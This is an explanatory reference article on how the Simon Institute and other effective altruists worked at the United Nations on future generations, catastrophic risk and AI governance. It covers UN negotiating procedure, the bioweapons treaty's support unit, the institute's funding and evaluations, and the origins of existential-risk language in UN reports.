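# Effective altruists at the United Nations: future generations, global catastrophic risk and AI

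## What does a reader need to know about longtermism and the UN?

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the work that does the most good for the resources used. Its early members gave mostly to charities working on global health and poverty. Many have since adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. From 2021, a small group of them took this view to the United Nations. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank, led the effort. According to the EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, it aims to help policy networks reduce global catastrophic risks.

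In September 2021, UN Secretary-General António Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, a report proposing reforms. It led to the Summit of the Future in New York three years later, where states adopted the Pact for the Future and its two annexes, the Declaration on Future Generations and the Global Digital Compact. The Compact committed states to a scientific panel and a recurring dialogue on AI, and both now exist. It is much less clear whether any of these changes left the UN better able to handle a catastrophe, or how many would have happened without effective altruists.

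A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm worldwide, such as from an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. If an engineered virus killed a tenth of the world's population and the survivors rebuilt within a century, that would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. If the virus killed everybody, or left so few people that civilisation never recovered, it would be both. A government can want to prevent the first outcome without holding any theory about the far future. Longtermists put great extra weight on preventing the second because it would also remove everyone who would have lived afterwards.

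The UN now uses "future generations" to mean roughly those people. In the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), states define them as "all those generations that do not yet exist", which excludes children and young people alive today. The distinction matters because the UN has run youth programmes for decades, and young people can speak for themselves at meetings.

### Who does what at the UN

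Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. A new session opens every September and runs for a year. UN texts often give dates by session number, so "the eighty-third session" means the year that begins in September 2028. The Secretary-General heads the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff. He can propose anything, but a proposal that needs a new intergovernmental body or new money from the regular budget requires the member states' approval.

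Funding decisions go through the Fifth Committee, the Assembly's budget committee, on which every state also sits. When a draft resolution would cost money, the Secretariat has to tell states how much, and the committee then argues over what to fund, usually in the last weeks of the year. A new body can therefore be formally created months before it has any staff. States likewise adopted the Pact before settling much of its funding. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024) records that the Secretariat told delegates at the adoption that the Secretary-General would submit proposals on resources in 2025 and later years.

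### How states agree on a text

For a large negotiation, the Assembly's president picks co-facilitators, two states whose diplomats draft the text and lead the talks. The Summit had three pairs: Germany and Namibia for the Pact, Sweden and Zambia for the Compact, and Jamaica and the Netherlands for the Declaration. Each pair collected views, wrote a first version (a "zero draft"), took comments and circulated revisions. An outside group probably has its best chance early in this process, before states become attached to particular phrases.

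When the co-facilitators think a text is nearly done, they put it under a silence procedure, sending it to every state with a deadline. If no state objects by then, the text stands. An objection "breaks" the silence and reopens talks. The clearest written account of the steps dates from the pandemic, when the Assembly could not meet and used silence to adopt decisions outright. The deadline then had to be at least 72 hours away, according to a note on voting from the United Nations (2020). If a state objected, the Assembly's president could send the draft and the objections back to its sponsors or to a facilitator, according to a letter quoted in Social Watch's *COVID-19 & UN Silence Procedure* (2020). Any revised draft went through another round of silence, as IISD's *UN Bodies Formalize Silence Procedure for Decision Making During Pandemic* also describes. In ordinary times the procedure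 only tests a draft, and formal adoption comes later in the Assembly hall.

The aim of all this is consensus, which at the UN means that states adopt a text without a vote. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for organisers of student simulations, reports that roughly 80% of Assembly resolutions pass this way. Consensus is weaker than unanimity, because a state can dislike several paragraphs, put its reservations on the record and still let the text through if it finds nothing bad enough to force a vote.

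States could put every resolution to a vote. The United Nations' *Action Phase* explains that most texts need a simple majority and certain "important questions" need two thirds. The guide's practical case for consensus is that Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a state that lost the vote has little reason to carry them out. Text adopted by consensus also becomes "agreed language", a term explained in *The Importance of Consensus at the UN* by C-Fam, a socially conservative advocacy group that follows UN negotiations closely. Diplomats can reuse this language in later texts, and opponents then have to explain why they have changed their minds. But consensus makes texts vaguer, because each reluctant state can hold out for a softer phrase, and the co-facilitators, who want every state to agree, have good reason to offer one.

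But a single state does not have a veto. It can force a vote, which it may lose heavily. States broke silence on successive drafts of the Summit texts, and on the morning of the adoption Russia proposed an amendment, with six co-sponsors including Iran and Venezuela. Russia complained about the negotiating process and wanted the Pact to stress that the UN belongs to its governments. The Republic of the Congo opposed the move on behalf of the African states. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 143 states voted against Russia's side and 7 with it, while 15 abstained. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote.

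### What an Assembly text can do

Under Article 10 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly "may make recommendations" to member states, so its resolutions do not legally bind them. Calling a text a declaration or a pact adds solemnity but does not make it binding. Only the Security Council can adopt resolutions that oblige states to act beyond the UN's internal affairs. The Assembly's one binding power over its members is to set the UN's budget and each state's share of it.

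UNITAR's *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), a handbook from the UN's training institute for diplomats, treats every resolution as a recommendation to states and a mandate for the Secretariat. The same paragraph can therefore be optional for France but an instruction to the Secretary-General. Through such instructions, the General Assembly can create a body, assign it staff, set a meeting date or order a report. It can also supply language for later texts, including treaties, which bind the states that join them.

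How much a paragraph achieves depends heavily on its verb. The last action in the Declaration happens to contain three of them in a row:

- States "decide" to hold a high-level meeting on future generations during the eighty-third session. The Assembly has the power to do this itself, so the meeting goes on the calendar.
- They "request" a report from the Secretary-General on how states have carried out the Declaration. He now has a task and a deadline.
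- They "take note" of his proposal to appoint a Special Envoy for Future Generations. Nobody has to do anything.

The third phrase is neutral, though it sounds like mild approval and a press release can easily present it that way. The UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms “takes note of” and “notes”* (2001) defines both terms as neutral, expressing neither approval nor disapproval. States adopted that wording in September 2001 as decision 55/488.

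Diplomats argue over these verbs because they know the difference. In August 2026, states negotiating measures to strengthen the ban on biological weapons disagreed over a sentence about the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines, a set of principles for life scientists. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the specialist Richard Guthrie, describes the exchange. The United States wanted to delete the sentence. Iran proposed changing "acknowledge" to "take note". China replied that an earlier draft had said "endorse", and that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

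### A test of capacity

A text can pass by consensus, with strong verbs, and still leave nobody able to do much. To judge what the Summit and its follow-up produced, this reference uses a test of its own, which is not a UN standard. A body has capacity to the extent that it has five things:

1. A mandate: states have told somebody to do the job.
2. Staff and money: there are people whose work it is, and a budget that does not depend on luck.
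3. Information: the body can find out what it needs to know, ideally from sources it can check.
4. Authority to make others act: it can require something of a government or a company.
5. A dated review: states have fixed a time at which they must look at the results.

Few bodies have all five, and some do useful work without them. A scientific panel, for example, can inform governments without having power over anyone. But whichever of the five a body lacks is a fair guide to what it will be unable to do in a crisis.

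The Biological Weapons Convention is a good test case because engineered pandemics are among most longtermists' top concerns. Unlike the Pact, the convention is a treaty, so it binds its members, which numbered 189 in September 2025. The chemical weapons treaty has an agency with its own inspectors, but the biological weapons treaty has no international organisation to implement it, as the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) notes. Instead, it has the support unit, a small office in the Geneva branch of the UN's disarmament department.

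Member states created the unit in 2006 to organise their meetings, encourage more countries to join and handle an annual exchange of information. They have renewed its mandate at each review conference since, and the current mandate runs to 2027.

The unit has few staff and little money. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) added one full-time post, but only until 2027, raising the staff from three to four. Member states share the cost on a scale based on the one for UN dues, and the conference had to urge them to pay in full and on time. Under UN rules, a meeting can't take place until the money for it has been received.

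The unit is perhaps half successful on information. Member states are supposed to report every April on matters such as their high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual disease outbreaks. As of September 2025, the most reports submitted for any year was 113, and 108 had been submitted for 2025. Even in the record year, about two in five members did not report. States also write their own reports, and the convention has no formal system for verifying them.

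The unit most obviously lacks authority. It cannot inspect a laboratory or order a state to do anything. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask the Security Council to investigate, but the five permanent members, including Russia and the United States, each hold a veto.

The next review conference must meet by 2027, evaluate the unit's performance and reconsider its mandate. Between conferences, the unit sends states an annual report, but they have not properly discussed it since 2022. Russia objects to the terms on which observers take part, and its objections have reduced the yearly meetings to formalities, according to CBW Events (2025). The United Nations' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that states had set aside three days that December, could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and ended the meeting on the first day.

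So the unit can handle a treaty's paperwork and meetings, but it could not manage a biological attack. States may still strengthen it. A working group has spent four years on proposals that include a mechanism for scientific advice, which would mainly help the unit get information. By late August 2026, delegates had formally or informally agreed 93.5% of the draft, according to the unit's count, reported in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. The group decides by consensus, and any part of the deal can lapse if the whole fails, which is why the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference warned that the process "risks imploding".

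### Timeline, 2021 to 2028

- March 2021: Maxime Stauffer and Konrad Seifert introduce the Simon Institute on the EA Forum, an online forum for effective altruists.
- September 2021: Guterres publishes *Our Common Agenda*.
- January 2024: Germany and Namibia circulate the zero draft of the Pact.
- September 2024: States adopt the Pact, the Declaration and the Compact at the Summit of the Future.
- March 2025: Guterres begins UN80, a programme of reform and cost-cutting.
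- August 2025: The Assembly sets the terms of the AI panel and the AI dialogue in resolution 79/325.
- February 2026: The Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members.
- July 2026: The AI dialogue meets for the first time, in Geneva.
- 2027: The dialogue is due in New York, and the bioweapons treaty's review conference falls due.
- September 2028: The Assembly's eighty-third session opens, during which states are to review the Declaration.

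## What did the Simon Institute set out to do at the UN?

Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer met in 2014 while studying international relations, and a year later they founded EA Geneva, a local effective altruism group. Seifert dropped out of university in 2016 to build it up. Stauffer studied complexity science and took a job at the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, which helps academics reach policymakers. For three years they ran a working group at EA Geneva on how officials make policy and how they could do it better, and by their own count interviewed more than 50 policymakers and researchers. In March 2021 they turned the working group into the Simon Institute. They named it after Herbert Simon, the Nobel-winning economist and political scientist who studied how people make decisions with limited knowledge and limited brainpower.

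Like Herbert Simon, the founders were interested in how people make decisions. They wanted to make UN officials better at thinking about extreme risks, and expected this to lead to better policy. They did not start with a list of demands.

### The theory of change

Stauffer and Seifert (2021), in *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)*, laid out their reasoning as a chain:

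1. The goal is for civilisation to flourish over the long term.
2. Civilisation has to survive in order to flourish, so humanity must anticipate and reduce global catastrophic risks and build systems that can withstand shocks.
3. Policymaking, in governments and international organisations, is the most influential way in which people deliberately coordinate around their values.
4. Policymaking needs four improvements. Public narratives should include future generations. Institutions should take their interests into account. Agendas should cover unlikely but extreme risks, so that the UN goals for the years after 2030, for example, deal with catastrophes other than climate change. And decision-makers should get better at using evidence, handling uncertainty and working through disagreements.
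5. The institute would work on decision-making, in order to build the capacity for the other three improvements.

Few effective altruists would dispute the early steps. The last step is the weakest, because better thinking by officials does not reliably change what states decide. A diplomat can leave a workshop understanding pandemic risk well and still vote as their government instructs. Michael Aird, a researcher who had commented on a draft, raised a version of this problem in the comments on the post. Seifert had told him that there were no voters to mobilise, since the institute dealt mostly with international civil servants. Aird replied that UN delegates still answer to governments, and governments to voters. Civil servants influence states by writing the reports that states react to, but they cannot vote in the General Assembly.

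### Multilateral, quiet and openly longtermist

One argument for multilateral work was that safety from a global catastrophe is a global public good, which benefits everyone, including people not yet born, whether or not they helped to pay for it. Each country therefore has a reason to leave the work to others. Nuclear war also arises between countries, and pandemics cross borders. The UN offered neutral ground, whereas other longtermist policy groups worked mostly on British and American policy, where the founders thought national security concerns heavily constrained what anyone could do.

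Geneva hosts much of the UN and the diplomatic missions of almost every country, so the founders expected work there to influence national governments. They also noted that local foundations held about $17 billion, which was hard for outsiders to access. Their best reason for choosing Geneva was probably that they had lived there since 2014 and knew people, since the rest of the plan depended so much on personal contacts.

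The Simon Institute planned to work as an insider. For the foreseeable future it would run no campaigns and make no policy recommendations of its own, and it would hold trainings with established partners such as UNITAR and the Swiss mission. Seifert thought it was too early to campaign: "public advocacy doesn't create windows of opportunity, it creates windows of implementation". Politicians under public pressure want to be seen doing something and choose whatever proposal looks best at that moment, and in 2021 longtermists had few finished proposals to offer.

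Seifert also cited research, much of it American, which found that the success of advocacy campaigns correlated with advocates' connections and knowledge of institutions, but not with budgets. This is modest support at best for the insider approach, since well-connected advocates may choose campaigns they can win. Aird brought up the climate and civil rights movements, whose marches seem to have created opportunities that insiders could later use. Seifert replied that public attention can help, but that it becomes hard to control and makes it hard to change course. Aird still leaned towards the insider approach.

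Outsiders can't easily check work that is done quietly. The founders said they had supporters inside the UN, the EU and the US whom they could not name.

The founders used longtermist language openly because concern for future generations was already respectable in politics, and because the language would help them find allies and remind them not to drift into unrelated projects. They left effective altruism out of their public image to avoid reputational risk, politicisation and conflict with the movement's other activities. But they still announced the institute on the movement's forum and asked its members for money.

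### Five signs of success

The founders gave themselves until mid-March 2023 to show first signs of impact, and their governing board had the power to shut the institute down. Ralph Hertwig, a Max Planck Institute director who sat on the board, described the board's task as finding out whether the two founders "are visionary, entirely naïve, or full of cognitive biases". Seifert wrote that they were unsure themselves. He accepted that the measures were fuzzy. Pilot projects, he said, would establish baselines by September 2021, leaving a year to collect data.

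In April 2022, eleven months before the deadline, the Simon Institute published an update on its first year, with some evidence on each of the five signs:

- Policymakers would use its insights and tools in their work. The institute had developed a tabletop exercise on pandemic preparedness, but diplomats had little time for it and many would have needed security clearance to take part. Two Geneva institutions had invited it to run exercises, and it was discussing its ideas on long-term institutions with the Swiss government.
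- Policymakers would better understand global catastrophic risks and longtermism. After one workshop, the UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council expressed an interest in understanding such risks better. The institute also found that many policymakers understood risk distributions even less than it had thought, which is a reason to offer training but no sign that the training works.
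- Longtermists would better understand international policymaking. The evidence is better here. The institute briefed researchers in Oxford and Cambridge, and brought about 30 people, half of them researchers and half from international organisations, together for a two-day workshop.
- Individuals would improve their career plans. The institute held about 33 advice calls. One person decided to stay at a French think tank, and another chose a master's degree in public policy over going into politics. It is hard to say whether these were improvements, and the institute itself expected most of the value to show only after a few years.
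- Its research would pass peer review. One of three submitted papers did. The journal *Complexity* accepted a model of how policies change, after major revisions, while two other journals rejected the other papers.

Of the five signs, an outsider could verify only peer review. It mattered least to the plan, because the institute did not intend the accepted paper to be directly useful to policymakers. The plan's reasoning depended on the first two signs, which had the least evidence. The board evidently did not close the institute, which was still raising money and advising diplomats in 2025.

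The institute described its estimates of what would have happened without it as educated guesses at best. It promised a more systematic impact assessment for the third quarter of 2022 and an evaluation of its UN work after the Summit. Either would be better evidence than its first-year update, which was also an appeal for funding.

### The first year and a $50,000 dinner

The institute raised about $156,000 in its first year. It sent six proposals to EA Funds, which pools donations from effective altruists and makes grants, asking for a total of about $600,000, and received $46,000. The funders seem to have worried mainly about its short record of engaging with policymakers without doing damage. They also thought an organisation would be harder to evaluate than two individuals, and harder to shut down if it failed. So they funded a minimal version, on the condition that the institute would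 not pursue any other grant above 100,000 Swiss francs until March 2022. By April, Seifert was the only full-time employee, with his salary guaranteed until June, and Stauffer was living off a university job.

On this budget the institute facilitated 18 events, published 14 texts, drew 504 attendees and built a database of 270 key contacts. These figures measure effort, not how much influence the attendees had over UN texts.

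The Simon Institute came closest to estimating the monetary value of its work with a dinner it arranged in November 2021. Biosecurity researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had come to Geneva for the yearly meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention's members, and they dined with senior people from national delegations and international organisations. The dinner cost $6,000 to $7,000, including staff time. A longtermist who makes biosecurity grants reported that they would have paid about $50,000 for it, which, taken at face value, is seven or eight times the cost.

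But willingness to pay measures what someone expects, and here there is a very wide gap between that and the outcome. The grantmaker would have been paying to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe for other people, and could not observe whether the risk had changed. The offer was also hypothetical, came from one person who already shared the institute's assumptions, and presumably depended on how much that person had to give away. It may leave out what would have happened anyway, since the researchers and the diplomats were coming to the same meeting.

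The institute reported new contacts, frank conversations and some unspecified usefulness to later projects. It did not report outcomes, such as a delegation changing its position or a government agreeing to pay for more staff at the treaty's small support unit. The $50,000 is evidence only that a funder with that grantmaker's views should probably pay for another dinner.

### The bet on *Our Common Agenda*

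By the time of the update, the institute's main project was the follow-up to *Our Common Agenda*, which had come out seven months earlier. The institute counted 17 of the report's 69 proposals as directly relevant to longtermist goals, and the Secretary-General's office had asked it to contribute to the follow-up. Before a Summit that the UN then expected to hold in September 2023, the institute planned to brief the Secretary-General's advisory board on multilateralism, support a new UN report on global risks, build an alliance of sympathetic states, host private dinners for UN leaders and bring longtermist thinkers to Geneva.

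The institute hoped this would have three benefits. Consensus at the UN might shift national priorities and eventually lead to new or updated treaties. The process would reveal allies. And the language might carry over into the goals that replace the current Sustainable Development Goals in 2030. Seifert wrote in 2021 that he expected most of the institute's impact to come 5 to 20 years later, so much of that period is still ahead in late 2026.

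The Simon Institute had also learned that talk of extinction put off officials who wanted to focus on progress, and that many of them found the proposed remedies techno-utopian. Security, development and human rights bodies each had their own vocabulary, so the institute adapted its message to each one and admitted that this might cause confusion. It found COVID-19 and the nuclear fears around the war in Ukraine useful as examples of how things could get worse.

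The appeal was for about $650,000 to employ both founders for two years, $4.3 million to build a team for *Our Common Agenda*, or $8.6 million to add specialists in biosecurity and AI.

### Sempere's questions

Nuño Sempere, who had published short evaluations of longtermist organisations the year before, offered to post an overly negative comment under the Simon Institute's update, and the institute told him to go ahead. He complained about the jargon and wanted to know what the institute's "mandates" from UN institutions involved. He also doubted that the UN mattered much, and he could not tell what the institute had added to its joint projects.

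Sempere put this last doubt in terms of counterfactual and Shapley value, two ways of assigning credit. Suppose the Cambridge researchers who organised the two-day workshop could have achieved 80% of its value alone, and the institute none. Counterfactual value is what would be lost without a given partner, so the institute's is 20% and the researchers' is 100%. These add up to 120%, so if every partner reports its counterfactual value, the movement claims more than it achieved. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging what each partner adds over every order in which they could have joined. The institute adds nothing if it joins first and 20% if it joins second, so it gets 10%, and the researchers get 90%.

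Both methods require an estimate of what the researchers could have done by themselves. The institute had only the organiser's word that its help was instrumental, which is encouraging but doesn't provide that estimate. Most of its work has the same problem because it chose to operate through partners.

Sempere also asked for a model of the institute's impact. If it wanted $4 million, how much would that improve *Our Common Agenda*, and how much money or policy would the agenda then move? He sketched a model in which the institute influences the agenda, which influences the next development goals, which influence foreign aid. He expected it to be wrong and hoped that the founders would supply a better one. The institute had named other routes, through treaties, national priorities and new allies, but had not estimated how likely any of them was or how much it would matter. Such estimates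 would have been very rough, but they would at least have shown which step the impact depended on most.

Even so, Sempere thought that funding the institute made sense because it had a small chance of producing a large benefit, and he found the work on *Our Common Agenda* potentially exciting. The institute thanked him and explained that a full response was never the best use of its time. It added that it had just secured about two years of funding and that its blog was written for a UN audience, so he might understandably remain undecided. It did not answer his main questions in that reply. Sempere later wrote that he had not been exactly wrong but had set a bar that was "in some sense inhuman", and that he would now give such feedback in private.

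### Who paid for it

Most of the money for the two years came from two sources. The EA Forum's entry on the institute lists $820,000 from the Future Fund as of July 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022), which helps the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn decide on his donations, recommended $381,000. The total was nearly twice the minimum the founders had asked for, and a little over a quarter of what they wanted for a full team.

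The Future Fund got its money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. The bankruptcy managers later tried to recover donations from some charities. It is unclear whether the institute received its whole grant or had to return any of it. The collapse made the decision to avoid effective altruist branding look prudent, because FTX's founder had been one of the movement's best-known donors.

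Other funders kept the institute going. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $1,461,194 over two years, according to its *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance General Support*. Longterm Wiki dates the grant to April 2024. Tallinn also continued to donate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $364,000, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $400,000. All these grants add up to about $3.4 million. None came from the Geneva foundations that had helped to justify the location.

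The grants do not measure the institute's results. In Tallinn's process, several advisers each estimate the value of giving each applicant more money, and the method deliberately favours projects that excite at least one adviser over projects that all of them quite like. This suits speculative work, but an award can reflect one enthusiastic adviser's hopes.

### The turn to AI

In 2022 the institute worked on catastrophic risk in general, because it thought a broad approach suited international discussions better and kept the institute from looking partisan. Only its most expensive plan included specialist work on AI. A year later it narrowed its focus to AI, according to its profile on Digital Watch, a Geneva-based guide to digital policy.

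The institute's published reason for focusing on AI was that it had come to see AI as one of the most consequential technologies of the time. This explains why AI deserved attention, but not why the earlier argument for breadth no longer applied. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had put AI on diplomats' agendas, which probably removed much of the fear of looking partisan. Money may have mattered too. Open Philanthropy made its grant under its programme on risks from advanced AI, though the institute had already changed course by then.

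Before and during the change, the institute co-wrote two UN reports on existential and escalating risks. It then followed the negotiations on the Compact through 2024, responding to successive drafts, and in 2025 it made recommendations on the design of the Panel and the Dialogue. The institute had started out with no plans to recommend policies, but it now gave detailed advice on texts. Training remained a large part of its work. It ran a three-part series of AI briefings for missions in Geneva, courses in English and French for missions in New York, live demonstrations of AI systems, and sessions on subjects such as the governance of computing power.

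Luma's *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, a notice for an event in San Francisco, describes the institute's focus until September 2025 as a scientific panel that could quickly build consensus on AI's capabilities and risks, with support from both the United States and China. The institute was also exploring ways to help the two countries talk to each other directly.

The same notice stresses the institute's reputation for neutral facilitation and then explains how "the West" can keep authoritarian AI capabilities in check. These aims are in tension, and a Chinese diplomat who read this pitch to Californians might well question the institute's neutrality. The institute had warned in 2022 that adapting its message to each audience could cause confusion.

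### Is the UN worth the effort?

Sempere had expected the UN to be mediocre and not very relevant. He noted that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, came from outside the UN, and that the United States often prefers to act alone. The tiny budget of the Biological Weapons Convention lowered his opinion of the UN's competence. He also questioned the institute's premise that no country can make humanity safe from any of the key risks by acting alone. He suggested that if the United States, China and perhaps Britain avoided an AI arms race, that might be enough to leave the world in a decent position.

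The Simon Institute's case for the UN was mainly about agenda-setting, and it did not claim that the UN could force anyone to act. The UN has symbolic authority and some power over what governments discuss, and a phrase in a UN text gives advocates in many countries something to cite at home.

The budget example does not quite show what Sempere wanted it to. Member states decide what the convention's support unit can spend, so its small budget reflects their priorities more than the competence of UN staff. But the example still counts against the institute's plan, because if governments will pay for only four people to support a ban on biological weapons, training the officials who work there won't change that.

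New START is a better example. When two countries hold most of the weapons, they can bargain with each other and leave everyone else out. This works less well for a danger that almost any country could create, such as an engineered virus escaping from a badly run laboratory. Singer (2026), a China and AI specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, similarly argues that the United States and China cannot make AI safe on their own, because some of the most useful protections, including better physical security at biological laboratories, have to be in place worldwide. But he thinks the two countries must lay the foundation first. If he is right, Sempere was right that the work should start with the great powers, and the institute was right that a deal between them would not be enough.

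Recent events partly support both views. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht accepts that many of AI's worst dangers call for international action but argues that the world is moving away from it, with AI summits and the G7 making no progress. Leicht was too pessimistic about whether new institutions would appear. In the summer of 2026, the UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva for the Dialogue, and the Panel had its first report ready for them, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). But the divide named in the briefing's title supports Leicht's deeper worry about the countries that matter most.

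Another argument for the institute's methods does not depend on faith in UN procedure. Ebner (2026), in a report from Geneva's Graduate Institute, finds existing diplomacy on catastrophic AI risk slow, fragmented and lacking in trust. The report examines whether informal diplomacy, which reaches beyond governments and official negotiations, could make up for these weaknesses. Private dinners and briefings are a form of informal diplomacy, and they might do some good even if the resolutions they contribute to turn out to be weak, though this has not yet been established.

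A modest effort at the UN seems worthwhile, especially on risks that many states can create. The case is weaker for frontier AI because so much depends on the US and Chinese governments, and the institute seems to have drawn a similar conclusion when it began to explore mediation between them. The sums are small. The $400,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025 was about 1% of that year's round. A slim chance of improving how governments handle a catastrophe could justify such spending, but nobody has shown how likely that improvement is.

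The founders' claim that longtermists were neglecting this work is also less true than it was. The Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab* describes a new programme at the university that aims to build the relationships and diplomatic skills that agreements on frontier AI will need. If several groups are training the same diplomats, each group adds less than the Simon Institute could have expected to add in 2021.

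## How did existential risk get into UN reports?

UN diplomats were writing about future generations long before effective altruism existed. The Charter of 1945 opens with a promise to save "succeeding generations" from war. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, states agreed that development should meet the needs of present and future generations fairly, and the climate convention they signed at the same summit contains similar wording. The diplomats at Rio assumed that humanity would survive, but worried that people alive today would use up resources or damage the planet.

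Some campaigners wanted the UN to have someone who would speak for future generations. The World Future Council, a foundation in Hamburg, worked on the idea, and some states showed interest at the second Rio summit in 2012, according to the World Federalist Movement-Institute for Global Policy's *UN Representative Guy Ryder announces in Hamburg*. An early draft of the summit's final text suggested a high commissioner for future generations, but states agreed only to invite the Secretary-General to write a report. By 2021, however, Hungary had an ombudsperson for future generations, Malta had a guardian and Wales had a commissioner.

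The UN already accepted that future people matter when the longtermists arrived in 2021, but extinction was a newer subject there. UN bodies worked on nuclear weapons, disease and climate change separately, and few people there treated human survival as one problem with several possible causes.

### What Guterres wrote in 2021

When the UN turned 75 in 2020, member states asked Guterres for recommendations. His response, the UN report *Our Common Agenda* (2021), gave future generations their own chapter and covered major risks in the next, alongside global public goods.

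*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) later quoted Guterres's main passage on existential risk at length. Guterres argues that where countries fail to provide public goods, the world gets public "bads" instead, which are serious risks to human welfare. These risks are increasingly global, and some are existential, because nuclear weapons gave humanity the power to cause its own extinction. He adds that new technology, climate change and diseases that jump from animals to people make such dangers likely on several connected fronts. He then calls for an effort to "better define and identify" extreme, catastrophic and existential risks.

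The drafting is fairly careful. Guterres treats extinction as a real possibility and ties it to a responsibility governments already accept. But he doesn't distinguish between three grades of risk, and he leaves the definitions for later.

His main proposals on risk and the future were:

- A Declaration on Future Generations, for states to agree at a Summit of the Future.
- A Special Envoy, to make sure that policy and budget decisions take account of future people.
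- A new purpose for the Trusteeship Council. This UN organ once supervised territories on their way to self-government and has had no work since 1994. Guterres wanted it to act for future generations. Kofi Annan had suggested turning it into a guardian of the environment and the global commons in 1997, so this idea had a history too.
- A Futures Lab, to help governments predict the effects of their policies over time.
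- A regular report on strategic foresight and global risk.
- An emergency platform that the UN could convene quickly in a major crisis.

The UN text groups the first four under long-term thinking, and IISD also highlighted the lab and the platform in its summary for people who follow UN policy. All six are presumably among the 17 proposals, out of 69, that the Simon Institute counted as directly relevant to longtermist goals, though its first-year update does not list the 17. The count depends heavily on how "directly relevant" is defined. Many of the other proposals were ordinary UN business, such as a summit on education, better political representation for young people and new measures to complement GDP.

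Longtermists were delighted and somewhat surprised. A week after the report came out, Moorhouse and Balwit (2021) summarized its proposals on the EA Forum in *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*. Their post describes the UN's interest as unexpectedly strong and notes that Guterres used the terms "long-termism" and "existential risk". Most effective altruists were evidently unaware of any campaign to put those terms in the report.

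Global Issues' *The future of the UN* (2021), a news report on the launch, describes climate change as the existential crisis. UN officials had been using "existential" that way for years, and Guterres had called climate change a "direct existential threat" in 2018. Small island states use the word for the danger that the sea will cover their territory. The word was therefore already common at the UN, but applying it to a whole class of risks that could end humanity was newer.

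### Who brought the term in?

A version of that broader idea had appeared in another major UN publication nine months earlier. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, contributed a signed seven-page essay, *Existential risks to humanity* (Ord 2020), to the UN Development Programme's annual report on human development. In an announcement by the Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked, Ord said that the UN already dealt a good deal with individual risks, such as nuclear and biological ones, but less with existential risk as a whole. The essay didn't commit the UN to anything, but it presented the concept to UN staff in a UN publication, which would have made it easier for a drafter to use the term the following year.

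The Simon Institute went further, writing in its update that Ord and staff from two other organisations had "helped introduce" the concepts of existential risk and intergenerational global public goods into *Our Common Agenda* through personal contacts in the Secretary-General's office. The two organisations were the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology.

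There are reasons to believe this claim. The institute was not inflating its own record, since it was crediting other people and had been open for only six months when the report came out. It also worked closely with CSER and could easily have heard the story first-hand. But the sentence appears in an appeal for funding, where friendly contacts in the Secretary-General's office would appeal to donors. "Helped introduce" is also vague, and could mean anything from drafting a paragraph to having one conversation with an official who had already read Ord's book.

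Neither Ord nor the UN seems to have confirmed the account in public. In the Oman Observer's *Will we survive the next 100 years?*, Ord welcomes the inclusion of extinction risk in the 2021 report as a sign of growing interest, but does not mention having played a part in it. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) observe that the field's ideas had appeared in reports from the Secretary-General. That is weak corroboration, since they worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER, and they do not explain how the ideas got there.

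The UN's description of who contributed is much broader. Global Issues lists thought leaders, diplomats, The Elders (a group of former heads of state and other senior figures) and the results of a huge public consultation for the UN's anniversary. Participants in the consultation named climate change and the environment as the top long-term challenge. Guterres had also commissioned a companion report on young people and future generations, Our Future Agenda. Ord and his colleagues may still have contributed the phrase "global catastrophic or even existential risks", which a public consultation dominated by climate change would probably not have produced.

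Most likely, a few researchers supplied vocabulary and an argument to officials who were already looking for a way to write about COVID-19, climate change and whatever might come next. The proposals on future generations have older origins. The World Federalist Movement-Institute for Global Policy attributes the Envoy to the World Future Council's earlier work and to interested states, and its account of the campaign does not mention effective altruists.

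### The disaster risk office

Guterres had asked for somebody to define and identify existential risks. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) took up part of that task. It looks after the Sendai Framework, a non-binding 2015 agreement in which states set out how they would reduce deaths and losses from disasters by 2030. Earlier disaster agreements had dealt mainly with natural hazards such as floods and earthquakes. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–19 May 2023* (2023) explains that states broadened the subject in 2015 to include hazards that people create, including technological and biological ones.

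This broadening gave longtermists an opening. If the framework already covered dangerous technology, UNDRR could study AI or engineered viruses without asking states for a new mandate. The framework was also due for a midterm review, which was open to outside contributions.

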